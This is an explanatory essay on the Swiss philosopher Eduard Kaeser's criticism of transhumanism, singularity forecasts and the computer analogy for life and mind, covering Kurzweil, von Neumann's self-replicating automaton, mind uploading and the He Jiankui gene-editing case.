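# Eduard Kaeser's criticism of transhumanism, the singularity and AI hype

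## Eduard Kaeser and the ideas he criticizes

Eduard Kaeser, born in Bern in 1948, is a Swiss physicist and philosopher who writes essays on science and technology, mostly for newspapers. He publishes in the Zurich daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), in the online magazine Journal21 and on his own blog. Much of his writing criticizes techno-utopianism, the expectation that technology will by itself bring about a good or perfect society, and AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do or will soon do that go beyond the evidence.

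Those expectations are based partly on two older ideas, transhumanism and the technological singularity. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. A person can accept either idea without the other, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the singularity, accepts both.

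### Career and works

According to *CV Eduard Kaeser*, which runs to 2018, Kaeser studied theoretical physics at the University of Bern, then history of science and philosophy. He earned his doctorate in philosophy in the science faculty with a thesis called "Fortschritt und Verdrängung" ("Progress and Displacement" or "Progress and Repression"). He taught at the university on temporary contracts and worked for a coordination office for general ecology. He also wrote a habilitation, the second thesis that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of future professors, called "The Stranger, the Animal, the Automaton". His supervisor died and Kaeser never submitted it, but part of it went into a later book. Until 2012 he earned his living teaching physics and mathematics at a Gymnasium, an academic secondary school.

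So he comes to AI from outside the field. He has the physics to follow an argument about growth curves or computation, and his form is the short essay for general readers, which leaves room for a distinction or an objection and hardly any for a full proof. His books up to 2018 are:

- *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* (The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability, 2007)
- *Pop Science* (2009)
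- *Kopf und Hand* (Head and Hand, 2011)
- *Multikulturalismus revisited* (2012)
- *Trost der Langeweile* (The Consolation of Boredom, 2014)
- *Artfremde Subjekte* (Subjects of an Alien Kind, 2015), the book that took in part of the habilitation
- *Die Welträtsel sind nicht gelöst* (The Riddles of the World Are Not Solved, 2017)
- *Der Mensch im Technozän* (The Human Being in the Technocene, 2018)

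A collection of essays on AI, Schwabe Verlag's *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* (2025), followed in December 2025.

Kaeser describes his later interest as anthropology in the age of the artificial, where anthropology means the philosophical question of what a human being is. His NZZ column series, "Conditio techno-humana", has the same theme. He has written about it for years, under headlines such as "Alan Turing and His Dangerous Idea" in 2012, "The Brain Does Not Compute" in 2016 and "Braggarts of Immortality" in November 2017.

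In two essays from early 2026, Kaeser criticizes premises that transhumanists and singularity theorists depend on, although neither essay uses the words "transhumanism" or "singularity" or mentions Kurzweil. In *Leben als Rechenprozess* ("Life as a Process of Computation"), Kaeser (2026) asks how far one can push the analogy between organism and computer. In *Wissenschaft made in China*, which the NZZ printed on 6 March, he writes about gene editing and national rivalry.

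### Transhumanism

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *Unsterblichkeit 2.0*, trace the first transhumanist programme to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957 and say its following has grown slowly since the 1980s. They are hostile to transhumanism, but the dating is uncontroversial. Huxley wanted humanity to take charge of its own development, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His successors proposed more specific means: drugs, gene editing, prostheses, brain implants, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. They use "transhuman" for a being in transition and "posthuman" for one that has already left central conditions of human life behind.

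Transhumanists usually begin with points almost everyone accepts, such as that medicine already postpones death and schooling already improves mental abilities. They then ask why humans should stop at the present average. Most also argue that adults should decide what to do with their own bodies. In practice, transhumanism centres on human enhancement, which means changing healthy people to give them better abilities rather than curing illness.

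### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of the singularity has separate origins. Early in the twentieth century, the American writer Henry Adams drew history as a curve bending towards the vertical. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Neither man explained what would drive the curve upward.

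In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war, described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI builds ever better AI. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought that someone would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century.

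Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its name and a timeframe in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The term referred to the point at which our old models of the world stop working. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to the singularity: AI, computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The last two are forms of human enhancement, which partly explains why readers have confused the singularity with transhumanism ever since.

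Kurzweil put dates on the idea. Brödner (2001), in *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens*, a review of new books on AI, quoted his forecast that humans would lose their place as the most intelligent and capable beings on Earth before the end of the 21st century. Kurzweil went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicting that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, rather than be taken over by them, and to share in the growth of intelligence.

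The books found readers. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021) notes that the singularity had become increasingly important to both movements over the preceding twenty years. He classes Kurzweil as a posthumanist, along with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler.

### The law of accelerating returns

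Kurzweil bases his dates on his "law of accelerating returns". He argues that each generation of tools helps engineers build the next, so a technology's power and the amount of that power a dollar buys grow exponentially, each multiplying by a constant factor over equal periods. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that another then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the exponential growth continues. His law is therefore broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

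People misjudge exponential growth even though the arithmetic is simple. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years and by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, in twenty. If that quantity is the computing power a dollar buys, a calculation that cost a million dollars at the start costs about one dollar after twenty years. The twentieth year adds as much as had accumulated in all the years before it, so such growth can look unimpressive until quite late. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the quantity doubles every two years instead, it grows by a factor of only 1,024 in twenty years and takes forty to grow a millionfold.

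The same arithmetic gives Kurzweil a good reply to anyone who thinks he has underestimated how much computing the brain does. He estimated that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to match it. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, yearly doubling would make up the difference in about ten years. The reply doesn't address the objection that what the brain does isn't computing.

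Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general, where it is much shakier. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of this century ran at twice the pace of the year 2000 and each later decade doubled the pace again, the century would contain 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 pace, close to his published figure of 20,000. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, takes the reasoning literally and finds that it soon becomes absurd. On Kurzweil's account, twenty years at the pace of 2000 would equal the technical achievement of the whole twentieth century. The next equal amount would take fourteen years, the one after that seven, and so on. Bess replies that exponential growth cannot last in practice.

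If each interval were exactly half the previous one, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on would add up to 28 years, and an infinite number of twentieth centuries' worth of progress would occur before 2028. Kurzweil's argument doesn't require this. A rate of progress that doubles smoothly each decade gives intervals of roughly 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, which shrink ever more slowly and never converge on a single date. Kurzweil chose 2045 because the numbers are very large by then, not because an exponential curve becomes vertical at that point. The worse problem is that, although engineers can measure the price of a calculation, nobody knows how to count how many twentieth centuries' worth of progress have occurred since 2000, so nobody can say whether this part of the law has held.

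### From cheap computing to superintelligence

Even if the trend in computing holds, further premises are needed to conclude that it will lead to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

1. Whatever makes people intelligent is something a computer can do. Many defenders rely here on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever material it runs on. For machine performance they need less than that. A program could outdo every chemist without having any inner life.
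2. Someone finds the right programs. A fast computer with nothing useful to run is a heater. Kurzweil expected brain scans to reveal the principles; AI companies have since got further by training large networks on data. An objection to brain copying therefore doesn't touch the machines that people actually build.
3. Improvements compound. Good's argument shows that a machine could improve its successor, and leaves open by how much. If each round of redesign adds 50 per cent, ability is more than 3,000 times the starting level after twenty rounds. If the first round adds 50 per cent, the second 25, the third 12.5 and so on, ability never gets past about 2.4 times the start, however many rounds follow.
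4. Thinking is what holds the world back. Cell cultures grow at their own speed, and clinical trials and power stations take years. A superintelligence might find ways around some of those delays, but change "too fast to foresee" requires that it get around most of them.

None of these premises is silly, and rejecting one does not refute the others. The third and fourth concern questions of degree that only experience can settle.

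### Four claims that travel together

Popular accounts of the singularity tend to run four claims together, and an objection to one often passes for an objection to all.

The prediction that machines will surpass us is about performance, so tests can confirm or undermine it. Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the structure of the brain, requires more. The copy would have to think and also be the same person, or the original would gain nothing. Landgrebe and Smith argue from the physics of complex systems that nobody can achieve digital immortality on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If they are right, uploading fails, but a machine built very differently from a brain could still outperform people at everything they do.

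The claim that humans should be enhanced is a value judgement, which no growth curve can establish. It doesn't depend on AI either. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, whose case Kaeser discusses in *Wissenschaft made in China*, attempted enhancement without superintelligence when he edited the genomes of human embryos in 2018 to make them immune to HIV.

Another claim is that superintelligence will bring either salvation or ruin. People who fully agree on the first claim disagree about which to expect. Kurzweil is hopeful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his 2014 book, fears that the fate of our species would depend on a superintelligence as the fate of the gorillas now depends on us. Mocking the hope of paradise does not address Bostrom's worry.

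### Where Kaeser and his opponents part

In his 2026 essays, Kaeser makes no forecast about the first of the four claims. He even grants that research has begun to blur the line between living and computing processes, but he objects to the premises and the values.

Kaeser thinks that comparing an organism with a computer underestimates the organism, while Kurzweil treats the brain as a system that engineers can measure, understand and rebuild. Kaeser also rejects what he calls scientism, the conviction that science best answers every question and technology best solves every problem. Kurzweil expects technology to deal with disease, poverty and ageing. A more modest transhumanist can answer that scientism is wrong only because it claims to cover every question and problem, and that ageing may be a technical problem even if loneliness or injustice is not.

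Kaeser and transhumanists disagree more sharply about values. Kaeser describes He Jiankui's outlook as that of a designer, who aims to improve people instead of healing them. Kaeser also sees in gene technology a temptation to treat human beings as instruments. Transhumanists regard improving people as the goal, and many of them doubt that there is a firm line between healing and improving.

Finally, Kaeser and Kurzweil disagree about how to treat ignorance. Kaeser ends *Leben als Rechenprozess* by warning that an overstretched computer analogy can stifle the basic motive of science, the admission of "how little we know". Kurzweil expects steady doubling to fill the gaps in our knowledge of the brain in a few more years.

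## Whether life and mind are computation

Kaeser treats the computer analogy sympathetically before he warns against it. *Leben als Rechenprozess*, which he posted on his blog on 16 February 2026, opens with the common intuition that natural intelligence is a matter of living and artificial intelligence a matter of calculating. Kaeser traces this intuition to an old opposition between organism and mechanism, but concedes that AI research has been blurring the distinction for some time. He credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with the ideas that let people think of growth, self-replication and evolution as computing.

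By the time of his 2026 essay, Kaeser had been writing about the subject for fifteen years. His CV lists five earlier essays in the NZZ: "Der Mensch als Maschine" (The Human Being as Machine, 2011), "Alan Turing und seine gefährliche Idee" (Alan Turing and His Dangerous Idea, 2012), "Supermathematiker aus Silizium" (Supermathematicians Made of Silicon, 2015), "Das Gehirn rechnet nicht" (The Brain Does Not Compute, 2016) and "Das leere Gehirn" (The Empty Brain, 2017). "The Brain Does Not Compute" is plainly a verdict, but the CV gives only headlines and dates, so the reasons discussed here come from the 2026 essay.

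### Turing's machine

In 1936 Turing imagined a device with an endless tape for a memory and a head that moves along it, writing or erasing marks according to fixed instructions. The computation is finished when the head halts. To add one to three, written as a row of three strokes, for example, the head moves right until it finds a blank square, writes a fourth stroke there and halts.

Turing also showed that one such machine can imitate any other if someone writes that machine's instructions on its tape, which is why it is called a universal Turing machine. Instructions on a tape are marks like any others, so a machine can either follow them or simply copy them, and von Neumann's automaton does both.

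In Kaeser's strong version of the claim, a properly programmed head with endless memory and time will solve every computing problem. That is true if a computing problem means one that some step-by-step procedure can solve. In the same paper, Turing proved that some well-defined mathematical questions have no such procedure. He could not prove that his machine captures everything people mean by computing, but logicians accept this as a thesis, largely because rival definitions have turned out to be equivalent. Neither the proof nor the thesis implies that a cell or a brain carries out a procedure. Turing's 1950 paper on the mind related the mind-body problem to computability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*.

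### An automaton that copies its instructions

Kaeser's main example is von Neumann's self-replicating automaton. He dates it to the early 1950s, though von Neumann had already sketched it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. The automaton needs a stock of parts and a tape of building instructions. Mechanism A carries out the instructions, and mechanism B copies the tape. A control unit decides which of them acts when. A speaker on Web of Stories, a site of recorded interviews, goes through the cycle, which runs as follows:

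1. The control unit gives the tape to A. A follows the instructions, takes parts from the stock and builds a new A, a new B and a new control unit. The new machine has no tape yet, so it can't build anything.
2. The control unit gives the same tape to B, which copies it mark by mark without carrying out any of the instructions.
3. The control unit puts the copy into the new machine and separates the two. Both can now start again.

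The automaton builds its copy from a tape that describes only the machine, and B duplicates the tape without needing a description of it. Suppose the instructions for building A, B and the control unit take 1,000 marks. If the tape also had to describe itself mark by mark, its length L would have to be at least 1,000 + L, which is impossible for any finite tape. The automaton could instead try to inspect its own body and rebuild what it finds, but it would then be examining the parts it was using to do the examining, whereas a tape stays unchanged while the automaton reads it.

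The arrangement also makes heredity possible. B passes a changed mark on the tape to every later generation, whereas a dent in the parent's casing isn't inherited, because A builds from the tape. If the changed mark is in the description of A or B, the offspring probably won't be able to reproduce. But the tape may also describe an extra device that reproduction doesn't require, and a change there can produce a working automaton with a new trait. Von Neumann therefore thought that most such mutations would be lethal, but not all. Kaeser sees this as the key to an open-ended evolution of automata, in which a machine can build something more complex than itself.

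Von Neumann noticed the resemblance to biology and said the instructions were "roughly effecting the functions of a gene" (quoted in History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*). Binghamton University's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* compare A, which reads the tape, to the ribosomes that read genetic information to make proteins, and B, which copies the tape, to the polymerases that duplicate DNA. Biologists already knew in 1948 that DNA carried heredity, but Watson and Crick didn't publish its structure until 1953. A mathematician got this close to the biological mechanism by asking what self-reproduction logically requires, which is the best evidence for the computational view in Kaeser's essay.

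In March 1955 von Neumann told the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he considered his work on self-reproduction "very incomplete" and that its terms would hardly surprise a geneticist. Lederberg replied on 3 April that only the whole assembly reproduces, so there is no need to imagine a "self-reproducing particle". A tape cannot copy anything on its own, which popular accounts of genes often miss. Both letters are now at the National Library of Medicine.

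The parallel is weakest in the stock of parts, because von Neumann solved the logical problem of reproduction but took metabolism for granted. He deliberately treated his elements as "black boxes", with known responses to known stimuli, and left their inner structure to physiologists and chemists. A cell has no stock of finished parts. It has to make most of its own from food while also keeping itself from falling apart.

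### A tool for explaining life, or what life is

Kaeser distinguishes using computers to explain life from claiming that life is itself a computing process. He considers the first trivial, and few biologists would disagree. Meteorologists, for example, simulate storms on computers without assuming that a storm is a computation. He considers the second claim very ambitious.

In his view, researchers have so far fulfilled it mainly through simulation. His best-known example is the mathematician John Conway's cellular automaton, a grid on which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and an empty one comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that travel, multiply and die out. The physicist Stephen Wolfram hoped to model the whole biological and physical universe with such rules. In the late 1980s Christopher Langton launched "artificial life", which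 was supposed to move from life as we know it to life as it could be.

Other researchers applied the idea to real molecules. In the 1960s François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed a kind of programming language for protein synthesis. In the 1970s the computer scientist Charles Bennett compared the enzyme RNA polymerase to a Turing machine. (Kaeser describes the enzyme as central to DNA replication, but its main function is to transcribe DNA into RNA.) Kaeser also cites a recent complaint by the molecular biologist Hashim al-Hashimi that his colleagues still tend to treat biomolecules as black boxes that turn input into output. Von Neumann had made this assumption for convenience, but according to al-Hashimi, nobody yet has a "wetware" description of how molecular sequences control the processing.

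From this Kaeser concludes that the analogy is handy, seductive and probably inadequate. He argues that living things are far more complex than people had supposed, that we made computers but not life, and that the organic is "inexact". He also paraphrases von Neumann as saying that the best model of a living system is the system itself. Kaeser offers these points as reasons for caution and says explicitly that they do not count against the analogy as such. He sees a danger of reductionism, in which people mistake a description of the parts and their rules for a complete account of the organism.

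These reasons vary in strength. People built computers and not organisms, which may explain why they understand computers better but has no bearing on whether organisms compute. Even that explanation is weaker than it was, since engineers build today's AI models by training them and often can't say how the resulting models work.

Complexity is a better reason. In 1948 von Neumann estimated that the central nervous system had about 10¹⁰ neurons and a computer had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of elements, a difference of roughly a factor of a million. A large processor now has more than 10¹¹ transistors, but this closes the gap only if a neuron, which is a living cell, counts as one part just as a transistor, which is a switch, does. If we count molecules instead, the organism still has far more parts.

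Inexactness is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Von Neumann thought the nervous system was partly digital, because a nerve impulse is more or less all-or-none, and partly analogue, because much else depends on the chemistry of the blood. He added that a digital machine can represent a continuous quantity very finely. The analogue machines of his day could not reach a precision of one part in a million, which a digital machine could achieve with six decimal places. If a brain signal is noisy at the fourth digit, calculating the tenth does not improve an imitation. The difficulty is knowing which quantities to imitate, and on that point al-Hashimi's complaint matters more than inexactness.

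Kaeser also quotes von Neumann in support of caution, but he reverses the quotation. In Kaeser's German version, regularities in automata may help people to understand and design organisms, whereas von Neumann said in the lecture that regularities in organisms may help people to plan automata. Von Neumann added that experience with automata could "to some extent" inform the interpretation of organisms, so the mistake does little harm to Kaeser's argument, but it hides von Neumann's hope of learning from living things how to build better machines.

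The history of brain science gives Kaeser some support. Grah and Kumar observe in *Wettstreit der Metaphern* that people describe the brain in terms of the technology of the day, such as a calculating machine, a network or a data cloud. They say these images help people grasp the brain's complexity but remain provisional. A defender of the computational view can correctly reply that Turing's definition of computation is mathematical and doesn't go out of date as technology changes, but still has to show that the brain fits that definition.

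### The functionalist reply

For a functionalist, pain is whatever typically follows injury and leads people to pull away and want relief, whether it occurs in neurons or circuits. Von Neumann's lecture contains a simpler example of the same idea, in which one machine multiplies with electric currents and another with decimal digits, and both really multiply. To conclude that a computer can think, a functionalist must also assume that it can do everything the brain does that matters for thought.

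The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objects that simulating every reaction in a leaf's photosynthesis produces no sugar. He is right, but simulating a multiplication does produce the actual answer, so the dispute depends on whether thinking is more like making sugar or more like multiplying. Kaeser's essay is almost entirely about processes of the first kind, such as growth, protein building and reproduction. Even if Kaeser is right that life isn't computation, thought could still be computation unless minds depend on being alive. Some philosophers hold that they do, but Kaeser's essay doesn't argue for that link, although it begins with intelligence.

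David Chalmers makes a careful philosophical case for the other side in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that consciousness accompanies the right functional organization, though he doesn't claim it is nothing more than function. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would either fade while the patient sincerely reported that all was well or vanish suddenly with one small replacement. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the patient would remain conscious.

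The argument depends on the word "exactly". The engineers treat each neuron as a black box, so their device works only if they have specified everything the neuron does that matters to the rest of the brain, possibly including its slow chemistry. Kaeser gives good reasons to doubt that anyone knows what such a device would have to do, though he gives no reason to think it impossible.

### What this means for mind uploading

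Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that to match nonbiological systems, people will "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". They might replace the brain bit by bit, or scan it and load the result into a computer. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, gives serial sectioning as an example of a scan that destroys the original. Technicians would preserve the brain and cut it into thin slices to record its structure.

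Uploading a brain would require a good part of the missing biology, even though von Neumann's mechanism B can copy a tape without reading it. Nobody has found such a tape in the brain, and the genome can't serve as one because it contains no record of what a person has learned. A scanner would have to recover memories and habits from the tissue itself, which is the kind of inspection von Neumann's design avoids, and someone would have to decide which features of the tissue to record.

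Even a perfect functional copy of a person might not be the same person, and Chalmers gives arguments on both sides. If a scan leaves the original unharmed, she and the copy in the computer are two people, and it's hard to see why destroying her would turn the copy into her. But if her brain is replaced gradually, and she survives the replacement of one small part this month and another the next, she seems to still be there at the end. Kaeser doesn't address this question in his essay. His argument is about the earlier question of whether anyone could make the copy.

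### Outperforming people without resembling them

Much less has to be true for a machine to surpass people. Chalmers argues that, unless something intervenes, there will be machines of human-level intelligence, which will lead to machines more intelligent than any human, and then to machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. One of his arguments for human-level machines uses brain emulation, and Kaeser's doubts weaken that argument. But Chalmers also allows for other routes, including machine learning. He doesn't need the machines to be conscious either, because a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it had experiences.

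*Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (Freethought Blogs, 2016) makes the same point with a joke mocking the psychologist Robert Epstein for denying that the brain is a computer. A woman named Victoria hears that Americans have invented a flying machine, learns that it has no feathers and declares that it cannot fly. The joke works better as a defence of machines, because aeroplanes can fly without feathers, but this doesn't show how birds fly.

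Mathematics supplied a real case on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859. It says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it tightly limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

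Claude is not alive, and nobody made it by copying a brain. Its network is loosely inspired by neurons, and it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The checker tests only whether each line follows from what came before, so none of this affects the check. The result rules out the inference that, because organisms are more than computers, computers can't beat them at the hardest intellectual work. Readers might draw that inference from Kaeser's essay, though he doesn't draw it himself. The result gives no reason to think that Claude is conscious, so it doesn't answer the criticism of talk about conscious machines that, according to Schwabe Verlag's advertising, Kaeser makes in his 2025 book.

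Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a program can check a finished proof without waiting for an experiment. Biologists trying to write al-Hashimi's missing description must still test their ideas on molecules and cells.

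## Improving human beings and escaping death

Transhumanists who want healthier bodies and longer lives need not settle whether minds are computations. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome who shares many transhumanist ideas, considers mind uploading highly implausible. In *zur debatte* (2023), a journal of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, he complains that critics caricature the movement as a plan to become immortal on a hard disk.

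### Why stop at normal health

Sorgner's central idea is that people should use technology to widen their limits, because this makes a flourishing life more likely. He points out that vaccines, antibiotics and anaesthetics are all less than about 250 years old. He also describes language as an "upgrade" that parents give their children and that makes them capable of reason. In that sense, he thinks humans have always been cyborgs, or steered organisms.

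Natural selection used to determine who survived, and Sorgner thinks people can now improve on it. He sees no moral merit in playing "genetic roulette", so he concludes that they should. Transhumanists disagree about whether enhancement is a duty, as many utilitarians among them believe, or an option that people ought to have.

Nick Bostrom, who fears superintelligence, has defended human enhancement. In 2006 he and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence should say whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks both would be bad, she should explain why the present level is the best. She could argue, for instance, that any large change is risky, but she can't simply say that this is how people are.

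### Longer lives and endless ones

The same test applies to lifespan. Hardly anyone wants to shorten healthy lives by ten years, so people who oppose lengthening them should explain why. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that humans and their technology would be able to "change the nature of mortality" (Metzinger, *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, 2017). Google co-founder Larry Page launched the company Calico in 2013 to help people live longer. A student columnist gave a more personal motive in *The technologist's stone* (The Stanford Daily, 2017), expecting death to bring only "an ineffable and everlasting nothingness".

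Kaeser's "Prahlhänse der Unsterblichkeit" (Braggarts of Immortality) appeared in the NZZ on 4 November of that year. His CV lists it under technology, not medicine. The headline is aimed at people who boast of immortality, a much bigger claim than a longer life. Even if medicine stopped ageing altogether, people would still die from accidents, violence and infections. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult, half would die within about 690 years, and only about 1 in 22,000 would reach the age of 10,000.

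Sorgner asks for something far more modest, a longer healthy life. That has become an ordinary consumer topic. Stieler's (2025) interview with Metzinger about the fear of death, *Das ist sozusagen ein Bug in der Evolution*, ran in a magazine special on longevity, alongside advice on exercise and pills and an article on who profits from the boom.

### He Jiankui and the designer's standpoint

He Jiankui's team edited the embryos' CCR5 gene, which codes for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The government presented the case as one man departing from an ethical consensus. In 2024, the national ethics commission issued new guidelines on editing human genomes. In *Wissenschaft made in China*, Kaeser argues that the case was more than a breach of the rules.

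Kaeser calls improving people instead of healing them the "designer standpoint". It starts from desirable traits that someone can plan, not from medical need. He is right that the need was lacking in He Jiankui's experiment. The fathers carried HIV, but doctors could already keep the virus from reaching a child by washing the father's sperm, and He Jiankui's team did this too.

Kaeser's evidence from the Chinese language is weaker. The word *yousheng*, "good" or "healthy" birth, has overtones of high quality. He Jiankui also used the word *shengchan* in connection with his edited embryos, which can mean either the coming into being of life or industrial production. Kaeser finds this ambiguity ethically explosive, but German has it too. In the next paragraph, Kaeser writes of the "Erzeugung" of genetically modified babies, a word Germans also use for generating electricity.

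Kaeser's essay "Die Rückkehr zur Horde" (The Return to the Horde), posted a month earlier, helps explain what would be wrong with turning people into instruments "in the laboratory of society". He quotes Kant's distinction between things, which have a price, and persons, who have a dignity that nothing can replace, and says that people can reduce a person to her market value. Parents who want a child to be safe from HIV for the child's own sake don't do this. He Jiankui's experiment is a clearer case of treating people as instruments, because the children carried the risk of an untested procedure they didn't need, and others stood to gain the knowledge and fame.

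### Scientism and national rivalry

Kaeser thinks scientism becomes more dangerous when a nation adopts it. He borrows the term "bionationalism" from Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist at the University of Otago, who argues that nationalism drives China's effort to become a scientific superpower. Kaeser calls the result "Sino-scientism". Researchers still look for knowledge, but they also serve a bid for world leadership, and whoever leads sets the rules. He quotes Wang Jian, a co-founder of the Beijing Genomics Institute, on Western regulation: "Someone has to change that. Blow it up."

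Wang's remark shows contempt for Western rules, but not what motivated He. A Chinese court also imprisoned him, which is some evidence against seeing him as an agent of national policy, although Nie fairly asks how he was able to run the experiment at all.

Kaeser rejects the easy conclusion that human life counts for little in autocracies. In his view, ideas like He's have probably long circulated among researchers everywhere, not least because they could make money. Kaeser mentions an American entrepreneur who wants to start a company to research safe methods of making gene-edited babies. He also finds a Western form of scientism in Francis Bacon's "knowledge is power", a maxim from the age when Europe was becoming the centre of colonial empires.

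Kaeser quotes Robert Hooke's draft statutes for the Royal Society as an example of the older, unpolitical ideal of science. But the aim Hooke sets there is to improve "machines and inventions". European science had practical ambitions from the start, so if anything is new, it is only the race between nations.

Sorgner provides a more recent European example than Bacon. He says that all leading transhumanists are liberals of some kind, and he approves of their opposition to paternalism. Yet he wants the state to collect everyone's personal digital data, because he fears that research will otherwise flourish only in China while Europe declines. The state would sell the anonymised data and spend the profits on public health insurance. The purpose is decent, but Sorgner lets a rival's actions determine what Europeans should accept, which is the logic Kaeser warns about.

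Sorgner also comes close to scientism in Kaeser's sense. He expects products such as cultured meat, already on sale in Singapore, to change how people eat without bans, taxes or campaigns. He acknowledges that climate change may require other measures too.

Kaeser wants scientists to defend universalism as a fragile, cooperative achievement, though he leaves open whether this would end the arms race. Even a transhumanist has reason to want common rules, because if two countries each edit embryos only because the other might, both take the risks without gaining a lead.

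### The body in a world of devices

Kaeser (2004) argued in *Autonome Artefakte* that tools have been part of our changeable nature since the hand axe, so he doesn't defend an untouched human nature against technology. A practised carpenter, for example, no longer notices the hammer, which has become an extension of the body. Kaeser calls this the "natural artificiality" of human beings, a phrase from the philosopher Helmuth Plessner.

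Sorgner could agree with nearly all of that. He thinks taking a smartphone away from someone who uses it to control a hearing implant may violate her bodily integrity. Kaeser, who was still a schoolteacher at the time, describes pupils who handed in work late because a computer had crashed and felt wronged when he blamed them. He gradually understood that they wanted him to judge pupil and computer as a single unit.

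They draw different conclusions from this. Kaeser argues that every device both strengthens and weakens its user. A microscope, for example, sharpens sight but also narrows it. He worries that people will come to treat their bodies as artefacts to tailor with drugs, surgery or gene technology, and will think that a good life means only functioning well. In this article he does refer directly to visions of a "transhuman species", *Robot sapiens*, and he objects above all to the claim that nobody can stop such a development. He says that people remain bodily beings however far technology takes them outside themselves. Technology can even lead them back to the body, since city dwellers who no longer have to walk may want to walk.

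Kaeser continues the theme in his book of essays *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* (The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability), subtitled "Anthropology in a World of Devices". His CV dates the book to 2007, but the German National Library dates it to 2008 and lists bodily experience and materialism among its subjects.

Kaeser's "Ecce robot", subtitled "Are Robots the Better Humans?", appeared in *Kommunikation* (2010), an issue of the Deutsches Museum's magazine Kultur & Technik. He had already taken up that question in 2004, when he wrote that autonomous machines shift the burden of proof, so that people must now show what is so excellent about themselves. He cited the philosopher Günther Anders, who spoke of "Promethean shame" when people start to see themselves as defective machines. But the wish for improvement need not come from such shame, since a person can want better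 hearing without feeling inferior to a microphone.

### Adults who choose for themselves

In the 2004 article, Kaeser proposes that people stop asking only "Can we do what we want?" and also ask "Do we want what we can do?" If gene technologists promise him the ability to rebuild himself, he asks whether he wants it at all. It is a good question, and some adults will answer yes. Transhumanists defend these adults' right to rebuild themselves under the name "morphological freedom", which Thomas (2017), in *Super-intelligence and eternal life*, describes as taking on new forms through prosthetics or genetic engineering.

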